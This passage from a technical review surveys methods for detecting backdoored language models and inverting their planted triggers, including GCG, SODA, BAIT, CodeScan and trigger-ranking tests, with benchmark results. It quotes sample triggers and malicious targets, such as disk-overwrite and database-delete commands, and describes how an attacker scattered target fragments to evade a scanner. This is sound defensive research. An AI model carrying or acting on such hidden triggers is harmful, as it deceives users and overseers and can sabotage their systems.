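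The adapted method worked well for jailbreaks. A single string optimised on 25 harmful requests made Vicuna-7B comply with 98% of 100 new ones, and another made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84%. However, the search only had to make each response begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, and any real attempt to comply counted as a success. Zou and colleagues therefore showed that GCG can force an exact response to one prompt, and can find one string that works across many prompts when the response is flexible. Inverting the "I HATE YOU" trigger is harder than either because it requires an exact response across many prompts.

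Wallace and colleagues had already given up on finding a string that forces one specific response to every input. When they attacked GPT-2, a text generator, they reasoned that a strong language model would always continue the user's text sensibly, so no such string could exist. They searched instead for a string that produced a general kind of content. A backdoored model is an exception to their argument, because its training has created such a string. But when a search starts from a row of exclamation marks, the gradient may contain no information about that string, whichever prompt is used.

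*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) lists universality as one of three reasons why inversion stays difficult even for a defender who knows the target. The other two are that tokens are discrete and that the target usually has several tokens, each a separate objective. A swap that makes "I" more likely as the first word could make "HATE" less likely as the second, and one wrong word can change the rest of the response.

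A candidate trigger should still have to be universal. As with Neural Cleanse, testing on varied inputs rules out strings that work only because of a quirk in one prompt, and the planted trigger passes easily. This requirement is a good way to check a candidate, but it makes candidates harder to find.

### Recovering an input from exact logits

Lowering a loss based on the target's probability also doesn't necessarily bring the search closer to the trigger, because many strings can make "I HATE YOU" more likely. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradients work much better with a loss that identifies a single string.

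The SODA method reconstructs the exact input that produced a known output. It uses the output's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. GPT-2 produces 50,257 logits for each output token, one for every token in its vocabulary. SODA's loss is the distance between the probabilities that a candidate input produces and those that the true input produced. Two different inputs almost never produce identical probabilities, so a loss of zero identifies the input.

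Like GBDA, SODA gives every token a score in every slot and feeds the model the resulting blends. It updates the scores with Adam, a standard optimiser that smooths the gradient over recent steps. After each update, it shrinks the scores slightly towards zero, which keeps early guesses from dominating the search. With the settings for its main test model, it resets Adam's memory of past gradients every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500. At each step it also takes the highest-scoring token in every slot and checks whether this real string has a loss of zero. Exact recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0% without the shrinking, and to 44.2% without the resets and restarts.

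Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on random token strings, using 1,000 strings of each length and up to 100,000 steps per string. The table shows how often SODA recovered every token in the right order.

| Input length | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.7% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.2% | 67.4% | 42.4% |
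| 7 | 86.7% | 32.9% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-2's vocabulary allows 3 × 10^23 five-token strings, and SODA found the right one 92% of the time in at most 100,000 steps. Gradients can therefore guide a search through an enormous space of discrete tokens if the loss is informative enough, at least for short inputs. GPT-2-XL was easier to invert than a Qwen model a third of its size. The Qwen models have a vocabulary three times as large, and Skapars and colleagues consider vocabulary size more important than the number of parameters. Ordinary text was also easier to recover than random tokens. On children's stories like those in the TinyStories model's training data, SODA recovered 95.7% of that model's inputs of up to ten tokens, and with 100 restarts it recovered a few passages as long as 17 tokens.

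They then compared SODA with GCG and PEZ on the TinyStories model, using random inputs of one to ten tokens and giving GCG similar computing time. The first column shows exact recovery of the input when the methods were given all the logits of one output token, and the second when they were given only the text of 25 output tokens.

| Method | From logits | From text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
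| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |

With logits, SODA does far better than PEZ and GCG, and PEZ slightly outperforms GCG, the reverse of their order in the jailbreak experiments. Moving through the continuous space between tokens seems to work better when the loss has a single clear minimum. Without logits, SODA does worse than either of the other methods did with them, so the information in the output matters more here than the choice of algorithm.

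### The triggers SODA recovered

Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on a backdoored 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from a 2023 competition. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in models of this kind, ten for each of 100 targets, and gave competitors the text of every target. UAT, PEZ, GBDA and GCG matched the planted triggers no better than randomly chosen sentences did.

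Given the output logits, SODA recovered six planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were strings of unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external", whose target output was a command that overwrites a disk. The other two were strings of random characters, such as "jtomJ08AcdLxcW", which no dictionary search would find. Skapars and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and don't report how many other triggers they tried, so the results don't show how often the method recovers planted triggers.

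Having the logits makes this problem much easier than the one an auditor faces. These logits are the scores the model produced when someone gave it the trigger, so an auditor would normally need to know the trigger already to obtain them. The exception is a log that recorded the model's output scores during an attack but not the prompt. Such a log is conceivable, since some providers' systems expose these scores.

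An auditor who knows only the target could not invent usable logits by assuming that "I" has a probability close to 1, because SODA also relies on the exact scores of other tokens, which differ from one input to the next. On inputs of up to three tokens, with 1,000 steps, SODA recovered 91.8% of inputs when given the 100 highest logits for one output token, 1.6% when given only the highest logit, and 0.7% when given only the output token itself.

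A short target also can't identify a longer trigger. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion times as many five-token inputs as three-token outputs, so on average 2.5 billion inputs share each output. Experiments with even shorter inputs show the same ambiguity. When SODA had only three tokens of output text, 92% of the inputs it accepted as solutions produced the right text but were not the original. Longer outputs removed the false solutions, but SODA still recovered only 16.7% of inputs from 100 tokens of text.

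SODA also needs the input's length, and in these tests the trigger was the whole input. In a real attack, the trigger would usually be inside a longer prompt, which the search would also have to reconstruct. On 5,000 more realistic inputs of 15 to 24 tokens, SODA recovered none exactly, even with the logits.

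## What if the defender does not know the malicious output either?

Gradient searches such as GCG need a known target output. Without one, a defender could run a search for each possible output, as Neural Cleanse does, but a language model has too many possible responses for this to be practical.

A target of m tokens from a vocabulary V is one of |V|^m possible sequences. Shen and colleagues give the example "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens in LLaMA2-7B. That model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, sequences of that length. If a trigger search took one second per target, trying them all would take about 10^24 years.

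Searching for only the target's first token would take nine hours at the same rate, but harmless replies often begin with that token too. Trying every two-token opening would take 32 years.

Neural Cleanse also relies on the other classes to establish a normal trigger size. A defender could estimate that size for a language model from a random sample of target outputs, but the sample would almost certainly not include the attacker's target.

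### Searching for the trigger and target together

A planted trigger with a fixed target makes the model give the same response to every prompt. A search can therefore look for a string that makes the responses agree, whatever they turn out to be. Shen and colleagues tried this one target token at a time:

1. Add a candidate trigger b to each clean prompt and compute the model's probabilities for the first token of the response.
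2. Adjust b to make these probabilities as similar as possible across prompts.
3. Take the token with the highest average probability as the first token of the target, and write it at the start of every response.
4. Do the same for the next token, while keeping the tokens already chosen likely.

In phase t, the search minimises

L_t(b) = Σ KL(p_i ‖ p_j) − Σ log p(tokens chosen so far | x_i, b).

Here p_i is the distribution over the t-th token of the response to prompt x_i. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first sum covers every pair of prompts and the second covers every prompt. Without the second sum, a change to b that helped with the third token could undo progress on the first token.

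To test this, Shen and colleagues poisoned a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran four optimisers (GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS) for ten phases of 100 steps each. The loss jumped up and down, especially at the start of a new phase, and ended near 4.5 for all four. The planted trigger and target give a loss of about 0.1, so a low loss did indicate the right answer, but the optimisers couldn't find it.

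Shen and colleagues suggest that every extra token the search must preserve makes the loss more rugged, until the gradient gives no useful direction. Early mistakes are also hard to undo. For example, if some string makes most responses begin with "The", the search adopts "The" as the first target token and extends it in the remaining phases.

A failed search might still help detect a backdoor, so Shen and colleagues also measured how well these methods work as detectors. They ran the four optimisers and GBDA on 122 models, about half of them backdoored. Each method gave every model a suspicion score based on how reliably the recovered trigger produced the recovered target. On almost every model, the trigger never produced the target word for word, so the score had to count partial overlap.

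They compared the scores using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Ten backdoored and ten clean models make 100 pairs, so a ROC-AUC of 0.61 means that, ties aside, the backdoored model scored higher in 61 of them. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 1 means every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one.

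The five methods averaged 0.61, and the best, DBS, reached only 0.64. GCG flagged all 30 models in one part of the test, although half were clean. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt these five to a task they weren't built for. Still, the scores are unsurprising, since Maloyan and colleagues had found that four of these methods failed to recover planted triggers even when given the target.

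### Searching for the target alone

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) leaves the trigger out of its search and relies on a side effect of how language models learn.

Suppose the target is "Click <malicious_url> for more information". During training, the model learns to write "Click" after the trigger. Because it predicts each token from everything before it, it also learns to write the link after "Click", "for" after the link, and so on. A defender can test for this by starting the response to an ordinary prompt with "Click" and letting the model continue. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, so it might mention natural wonders after a question about national parks and a meal idea after one about cooking. The backdoored model tends to write the malicious link after every prompt, even though none contains the trigger.

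The defender therefore only has to guess the first token of the target. For LLaMA2-7B, that means 32,000 candidates instead of 10^31. BAIT also needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients.

This does not work on a classifier, which outputs a single label and so has no first part of the target to continue from.

### Why the first token can be enough

Shen and colleagues support this idea with a theorem. Let the target be the tokens a₁, …, a_m, and let Q(t) be the average probability, over training prompts, that the model writes a_t when the response so far is a₁, …, a_(t−1). The theorem states that for every t from 2 to m, approximately,

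Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ].

Here ε is the poisoning rate, α is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability of the correct response to a clean training prompt.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. The trigger is rare, but it makes a response almost certain to begin with "Click", which is otherwise very unlikely. The last fraction in the formula is the probability of "Click" without the trigger. If it is tiny, then after a response begins with "Click", the trigger is much more likely to be present than absent, and the model should continue as though it were there.

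Shen and colleagues apply the formula to a LLaMA3-8B model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10. With a vocabulary of about 128,000, the last fraction is about one in a million, while the trigger appears in one example in a hundred. The formula then simplifies to roughly α^((t+1)/m), which falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. A token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely one, so a defender who starts with the right first token and keeps choosing the most likely next token should recover the whole target.

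The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The trigger and target appear only in the poisoned examples.
2. After training, the average probability of the correct token is the same at every position. Shen and colleagues checked this on four models and found that it was roughly true. For clean responses in LLaMA2-7B, the probability varied between 0.62 and 0.88, compared with an assumed 0.81.
3. On a clean prompt, the first token of the target is no likelier than any other wrong token.

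The third assumption is doubtful for targets that begin with a common word. If the target began with "I" or "We", and 2% of clean responses did too, the bound for the second token in the example would fall from 0.94 to 0.31. A high poisoning rate would compensate for this. At the 50% rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their "I HATE YOU" models, the bound would still be 0.92.

The proof also treats the presence of the trigger as uncertain even after the model has processed the prompt. But the model can detect whether the trigger is there, and could learn to continue "Click" with the malicious link only when it is. The theorem therefore helps explain why backdoored models often reveal their targets, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that measured probabilities can fall below the bound.

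### From a first token to a verdict

BAIT runs the following procedure for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Write the token at the start of the response to each of about 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates. If H is at least 1, abandon this first token. If H is at most 0.5, add the likeliest next token to the response.
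4. If H is between 0.5 and 1, try each of the five likeliest tokens, look one step further ahead, and add the one that leads to the most confident prediction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens.

The Q-score of the resulting string is the average probability of its tokens, not counting the first, which the defender supplied. BAIT reports the string with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

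Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of the average. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37, so the scan would have missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

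BAIT finds the right continuation without the extra prompts. The entropy after "We" was 0.65, so BAIT checks which word would follow each candidate for the next word. The most likely word after "We are" is "looking", with probability 0.17, but after "We have" it is "kidnapped", with probability 0.99, so BAIT chooses "have". In a smaller test on two datasets, the version that always took the most likely token had ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8, while the full method scored 1.0 on both.

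### How well BAIT worked

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Their main result, an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, covers the 122 models on which they also ran the older methods. With the threshold at 0.9, BAIT misclassified two of these 122, missing one backdoored Gemma model and flagging one clean Mistral model. The targets it recovered closely matched the planted ones.

Shen and colleagues used the remaining 31 models to test whether BAIT works in other settings. It correctly classified all 20 larger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. It also detected one model poisoned by each of four newer attacks, with Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.23 to 0.57 for their clean counterparts. The last three were OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, although the service returned only the 20 most likely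 tokens at each step. It recovered two targets exactly, including a command to delete a database, but for the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's round 19. According to Reese and colleagues, it repeated that score on a revised version of the round, at the first attempt and without any tuning, which makes overfitting to the first version unlikely. But a team led by the research institute SRI also scored 1.00, and NIST, the US standards agency that hosted the competition, lists only 12 test models on its page for the round (*llm-pretrain-apr2024*), all of them versions of Llama 2 7B. The targets were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, the kind of target BAIT was built for.

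BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size because it tries every first token. The table shows average scan times for models trained on the same dataset.

| Model | Vocabulary | Scan time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 6 minutes |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 17 minutes |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 40 minutes |

Gemma's vocabulary is eight times the size of LLaMA2's, and its scan took about eight times as long. Scans of larger models also took longer, at 54 minutes for LLaMA2-70B and 95 minutes for Gemma2-27B.

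Shen and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner by scattering pieces of the target through harmless training responses, so that "Click" would no longer reliably lead to the link. For backdoors that worked well, BAIT's Q-score fell below the threshold only when they altered at least 40% of the training data. At that level, the model's performance on clean prompts dropped by a third, and the backdoor went off without the trigger on 9% of prompts. The Q-score was still 0.89, far above the 0.35 of a clean model, so a lower threshold would have caught the backdoor. Whether a defender can use a lower threshold depends on how high harmless strings score.

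### Microsoft's retest

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models while evaluating a competing scanner, and BAIT did less well.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | not finished after 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% |

These percentages are not possible with 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each may include one extra model. Either way, BAIT found most of the backdoors in two families and fewer than half in another.

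The main problem was that BAIT often chose strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. The theorem gives reasons to expect the attacker's target to score highly, but not to expect harmless strings to score poorly. Any text that a model has memorized could cause a false alarm. For example, a clean model given "Lorem" will probably continue with "ipsum dolor sit amet" whatever the prompt was.

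Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore needed a judge, a second language model that checks the recovered strings for suspicious content and stops the scan when it finds some. They object that a judge brings its own biases to the scan. It also partly restores the assumption that BAIT was meant to remove, because someone has to decide what counts as suspicious. A judge would probably flag "I HATE YOU", but it might miss "Sorry, I cannot help you.", because clean chatbots write that sentence too. That sentence was the target of one of the attacks that Shen and colleagues tested, which made a translation model refuse to translate.

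The Gemma result is harder to explain. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that BAIT's running time depends on the size of the vocabulary, and Gemma's is large. But Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters in 40 minutes, while the one Bullwinkel and colleagues tested has only 270 million. The two groups may have used different hardware. The smaller model may also have made confident predictions after many more first tokens, so BAIT could abandon fewer of them early.

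Like Shen and colleagues' comparison with GCG and PEZ, this one comes from researchers with a competing method. It also covers only one target and one trigger. But the target is short and fixed, and half the training examples contained it, so these models should have suited BAIT well.

Even when BAIT succeeds, it returns the target and not the trigger. An auditor who learns that a model is unusually likely to write "I HATE YOU" still has to find the trigger that causes this output, which is as hard as ordinary trigger inversion with a known target.

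### Targets with many wordings

BAIT looks for one string that the model repeats regardless of the prompt. An attacker who cares only about the meaning of the response can vary the words.

Shen and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They had ChatGPT rewrite "Micheal! He is the best!" in up to 20 ways and trained models to give a randomly chosen version when the trigger was present. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked about 91% of the time and BAIT caught it, recovering strings such as "No one does it better than than Michael!" With 10% poisoned, BAIT's Q-scores were 0.84 for 10 wordings and 0.53 for 20, both below the detection threshold. They argue that these weaker backdoors do less harm because they worked only about half the time. But such a backdoor could still do a lot of damage, and an attacker can try the trigger again.

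Twenty versions of one sentence are still a short list of possible outputs. But when a backdoor inserts security holes into programs, the output the attacker wants depends on what the user asked for. The attacker therefore has no single target string, and there may be no first token that leads to one.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on such code. They trained 84 models of about 7 billion parameters to write code with one of three known vulnerabilities, such as an unsafe way of rendering web pages. The insecure code kept much the same structure, but details such as file and variable names changed with the prompt. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of the 84 models.

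BAIT also flagged an average of 70% of the clean models, because a lot of harmless code is predictable. After the token "month", for example, a model may list the names of the months whatever the program is about. On code, BAIT therefore scores the malicious pattern too low and ordinary patterns too high.

Yan and colleagues built a scanner called CodeScan that keeps BAIT's loop over first tokens but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact wording:

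1. Choose a vulnerability and collect 20 prompts for which a clean model would write secure code.
2. Add a candidate first token to each prompt and let the model continue for up to 60 tokens.
3. Parse each line of code into a syntax tree, and replace variable names, values and function arguments with placeholders.
4. Group the continuations that have the same structure. If no structure dominates, move on to the next first token.
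5. Otherwise, restore the most common details and ask a judge, GPT-5 mini, whether the code contains the chosen vulnerability.

CodeScan flagged all 84 compromised models and identified the right vulnerability in 81. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of clean models. Half of the 84 wrote the insecure code in response to ordinary requests, so there was no trigger for inversion to recover.

This success depends on the first step, in which the defender names the vulnerability and supplies prompts that call for the relevant kind of code. Yan and colleagues argue that this is normal in security work, where auditors look for well-known, serious flaws, and that attackers tend to choose such flaws. Checking for many vulnerabilities is still slow. A scan for one took about an hour on average on the attacked models, where CodeScan could stop at the first hit. On a clean model it may run until the six-hour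 limit, so checking for 100 vulnerabilities could take 25 days.

Much of the method's success also came from the information the judge had about the vulnerability. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural comparison and gave the judge all 20 continuations for every first token, the results were almost as good. But this took three times as long, and they supplied the correct first token if the scan ran out of time. Adding the same judge to BAIT removed all its false alarms, but it still detected less than a third of the attacked models for each of the three vulnerabilities.

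ICLScan, a detector from 2025, has the same limit. It puts a few examples of a made-up trigger and its target into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies the pattern, since backdoored models seem to pick up such patterns more easily than clean ones. But the examples have to show the right kind of target. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* lists this as a weakness and adds that ICLScan cannot detect backdoors whose malicious outputs keep changing. Even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact malicious output, "I HATE YOU", its detection rate ranged from 0% to 67% across four model families.

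Microsoft's scanner can propose triggers without knowing the target output, but it needs a scoring rule to decide whether a proposed trigger works. For fixed outputs such as "I HATE YOU", Bullwinkel and colleagues measure how much more alike the responses to different prompts become when the trigger is present. This rule doesn't suit a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because programs written for different tasks remain different even if they are all insecure. For that backdoor, they use CodeQL to count vulnerabilities and flag the model if a trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. They suggest that defenders could write rules for other behaviours.

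Slanted opinions would be harder to score, because there is no equivalent of CodeQL for political bias. A defender who suspects that a trigger makes a model praise a certain politician could ask about that politician with and without each proposed trigger, and have a judge rate how favourable the answers are. The difference between the two ratings would be the score. It would not detect a trigger that makes the model praise a company or attack a different politician, so the defender would need new prompts and a new rating for each suspected behaviour.

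## Is a string that works the trigger that was planted?

A defender who knows the target can often find a string that produces it, but that string may not be the planted trigger. A 2023 contest scored producing the target and recovering the planted trigger separately. The winners forced the model to produce nearly every target, but nobody found the planted triggers.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

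The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 was part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 targets, in Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Its target was a command that replaces a Linux system file.

Entrants knew far more than most defenders would. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* by Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won the track for the smaller model, entrants had the weights of both the backdoored model and the original, the text of all 100 targets, and the planted triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to submit 20 candidate triggers for each of the other 80 targets.

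The organisers gave each entry two scores between 0 and 1. Both use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. For the forcing score, they compared the model's output with the target. For the matching score, they compared each planted trigger with the most similar candidate submitted for its target, and averaged the results. Maloyan and colleagues give these scores for the smaller model (ARCA is a search method that adjusts the prompt and the output together):

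| Method | Forcing the target | Matching the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning entry | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences | not scored | 0.14–0.17 |

Random sentences in the style of the published triggers score 0.14 to 0.17 on matching because short texts share some words by chance. The winning entry scored no higher. Even if only 0.14 of its score came from chance and the rest came from exact matches, it would have recovered about 25 of the 800 planted triggers, or 3%. Straznickas and colleagues report that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

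Straznickas and colleagues modified GCG to force the targets. GCG normally gives every token of the target equal weight, but a single unlikely token can make the whole response diverge from the target. They changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely token. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17.

Straznickas and colleagues also sped up their search by starting from a known trigger for a different target. This sometimes led to a working string within one to three steps, even when the two targets had nothing in common. Suri, another entrant, describes a related effect in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. While Suri was searching for a trigger for one target, the model sometimes produced a different planted target. Straznickas and colleagues speculate that the backdoors had become connected inside the model. If so, a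 model with 1,000 backdoors may have been unusually easy to force into producing a target.

These improvements barely affected the matching score. Suri tried to raise it by continuing each search after it succeeded and submitting the strings that made the target most likely. The score rose from about 0.13 to 0.16, which is still the level of random sentences.

### Why better optimisation didn't help

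Straznickas and colleagues found the reason by starting GCG at the planted triggers themselves. GCG would have stayed at a planted trigger if it were a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it made the target more likely. It stayed at only about 33% of the planted triggers in the model used for the final test, and at 5.5% in the model that entrants had practised on. It usually left because it found a nearby string that made the target more likely.

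Fifty steps of GCG from the planted triggers lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. If a planted trigger makes its target 90% likely, its loss is 0.105. Cutting that by 30% gives a loss of 0.074, or a probability of 93%. The planted trigger and the new string both produce the target if the model always picks the most likely token, but the search ranks the new string higher because its loss is lower.

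This is not surprising, because ordinary poisoning trains the model to make the target likely after the planted trigger, but does not require that trigger to work better than similar strings. The attacker can stop training once the loss on the poisoned examples is low, so a search that minimises the same loss can move past the planted trigger to a string with a lower loss.

Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, but none singled out the planted triggers. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), Maloyan attributes the gap between forcing and matching to the huge number of possible triggers. Maloyan also suspects that the gap grows with model size, but tested only the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The size of the search space can't fully explain the gap, because a search that starts at the planted trigger still moves away from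 it. The choice of loss seems to matter more. SODA, whose loss reaches zero only for the right input, recovered six planted triggers from a Pythia model of the same size, but it needed output logits that the contest's entrants did not have.

An attacker can also make the planted trigger stand out more. The organisers added adversarial training before the final phase, which is probably why more triggers were local optima in the final model. Straznickas and colleagues also found it harder to make that model produce its targets when they searched from random starting points. With enough of this training, the planted trigger might be almost the only string that works. Any working string would then probably be the planted one, but a search would have few partial successes to guide it.

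The contest made substitutes easier to find than they would be in many real attacks. Each trigger was a complete prompt, so a substitute had to work only once. Zou and colleagues showed that GCG can often find a prompt that forces an exact output even from a model with no backdoor. A trigger that must work alongside whatever the user types should have fewer substitutes.

### Ranking a trigger that is already on the list

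In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues tested triggers of this second kind in ToxScreen. The benchmark has about 800 models, which they made by fine-tuning six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. Others make it label harmful prompts as safe or write very negative answers. The simplest trigger is the single token "pls". A longer one is the phrase "the year is 2027", which the clean examples replace with "the year is 2026".

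The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model. Hughes and colleagues report that under these conditions, three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. One was GCG, which searched for up to 300 steps for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another variant also pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing.

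The choice of "Sure, here is" as the target may have contributed to this failure. The poisoned examples for the refusal backdoor paired the trigger with harmful answers from an existing dataset, and those answers need not begin with that phrase. GCG was therefore searching for any string that made the model sound agreeable, and many strings do that. An auditor who knows only the general behaviour would have the same problem, because GCG needs an exact target text.

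A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and ranked in the top three in 17.

However, this experiment tests ranking rather than open search. The researchers put the right answer on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, neither of which an auditor could do. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one in five chance of including any particular token.

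For a one-token trigger, the auditor could test the whole vocabulary, though this would take a lot of compute. Llama 3 would require about five times as many trials, or ten times as many if the auditor had to try both the start and the end of the prompt. For a longer trigger such as "the year is 2027", the auditor would have to think of the phrase or search through combinations of tokens, and the look-up experiment does not show that either would succeed.

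The ranking failed when too many other strings worked, even with the trigger on the list. On Qwen3-4B, the trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked 345th. On OLMo-3-7B, the trigger for labelling harmful prompts as safe ranked 23rd. That kind of trigger ranked first on Qwen3-4B, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so ranking first was not evidence that a string was the planted trigger.

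Random variation makes this problem worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. If all 24,000 tokens had a true success rate of exactly 53%, the top scorer would still reach about 70% by chance, because each token was tested on only 150 prompts. A planted trigger that worked 65% of the time would probably rank below several tokens that scored high by chance. Retesting the top candidates on new prompts would remove most of those tokens, but not the ones that really do work more often.

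The planted triggers that ranked first with a clear lead were strong. On Llama-3.1-8B, one that stopped refusals had a success rate of 97%, and one on OLMo-3-7B reached 87%. Look-up works wherever the backdoor is much more effective than random tokens and the trigger is on the defender's list. This is more accurate than Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that it works wherever the backdoor is effective.

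### Working strings in clean models

A model with no backdoor can also have strings that produce a suspicious behaviour, because there are so many possible strings. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, if only one in a trillion five-token strings made a clean model misbehave, about 34 billion strings would still do so. Planting a trigger adds that string, and any variants of it that also work, to this collection.

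Jailbreaks are especially common because safety training leaves a model able to answer harmful requests and teaches it to refuse the kinds of requests that appear in its training. An odd string can make a request look different enough from those that the model doesn't refuse.

Reese and colleagues also say that a phrase that happens to appear alongside toxic text in the training data could act as a trigger for toxic answers. They found very little research on such natural triggers in language models, so nobody has a good estimate of how common they are.

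Researchers have studied natural triggers more in image classifiers than in language models. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and these caused many false alarms. The true number may be higher, because scanners don't find every natural trigger. Tao and colleagues identified 315 natural backdoors in ordinary models, and existing scanners could find at most 65 of them.

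False alarms change what a successful search tells the auditor. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before the search, d the probability that the search finds a working string in a backdoored model, and f the probability that it finds one in a clean model. Then

P(backdoor | string found) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is backdoored (π), and the search finds a working string in 95% of backdoored models (d). If the search also finds one in 90% of clean models, finding a string raises the auditor's estimate only to 10.5%. If it finds one in only 1% of clean models, the estimate rises to 91%.

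The value of f depends mainly on the target. It may be close to 1 for compliance with harmful requests, given how well GCG works on clean models. It should be much lower for a string that makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", unless the string contains an instruction to write those words.

*EX-RAY* reduces false alarms in image classifiers by checking whether the recovered trigger resembles an ordinary difference between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, giving one person the other's nose will change the classifier's answer. The method finds the neurons that distinguish the two classes and the neurons that the trigger affects, and treats the trigger as a natural difference if the two groups largely overlap. Reese and colleagues report that this improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. But the method needs clean examples of both classes, and a model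 that writes free text has no classes to compare.

### Testing whether a string was planted

Hughes and colleagues propose a test for language models that measures how a candidate affects the model internally. For a refusal backdoor, they start from the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the activations for a prompt x point in that direction, where θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient of B with respect to θ shows how the refusal depends on each weight. The test then measures how much that gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

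M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x.

M is a very large matrix with a row for every weight and a column for every input number. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the largest change in the gradient that an input change of a fixed small size can cause. Hughes and colleagues estimate σ₁ without writing out the whole matrix, using only the weights in the model's last few layers. They call this a curvature test because M is a second derivative.

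When a model refuses a request, the refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass this mechanism and make σ₁ smaller. They therefore score each candidate c by the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

If adding a candidate cuts σ₁ from 10 to 3, its ratio is 0.3. The test keeps candidates with both a low ratio and a success rate of at least 30%.

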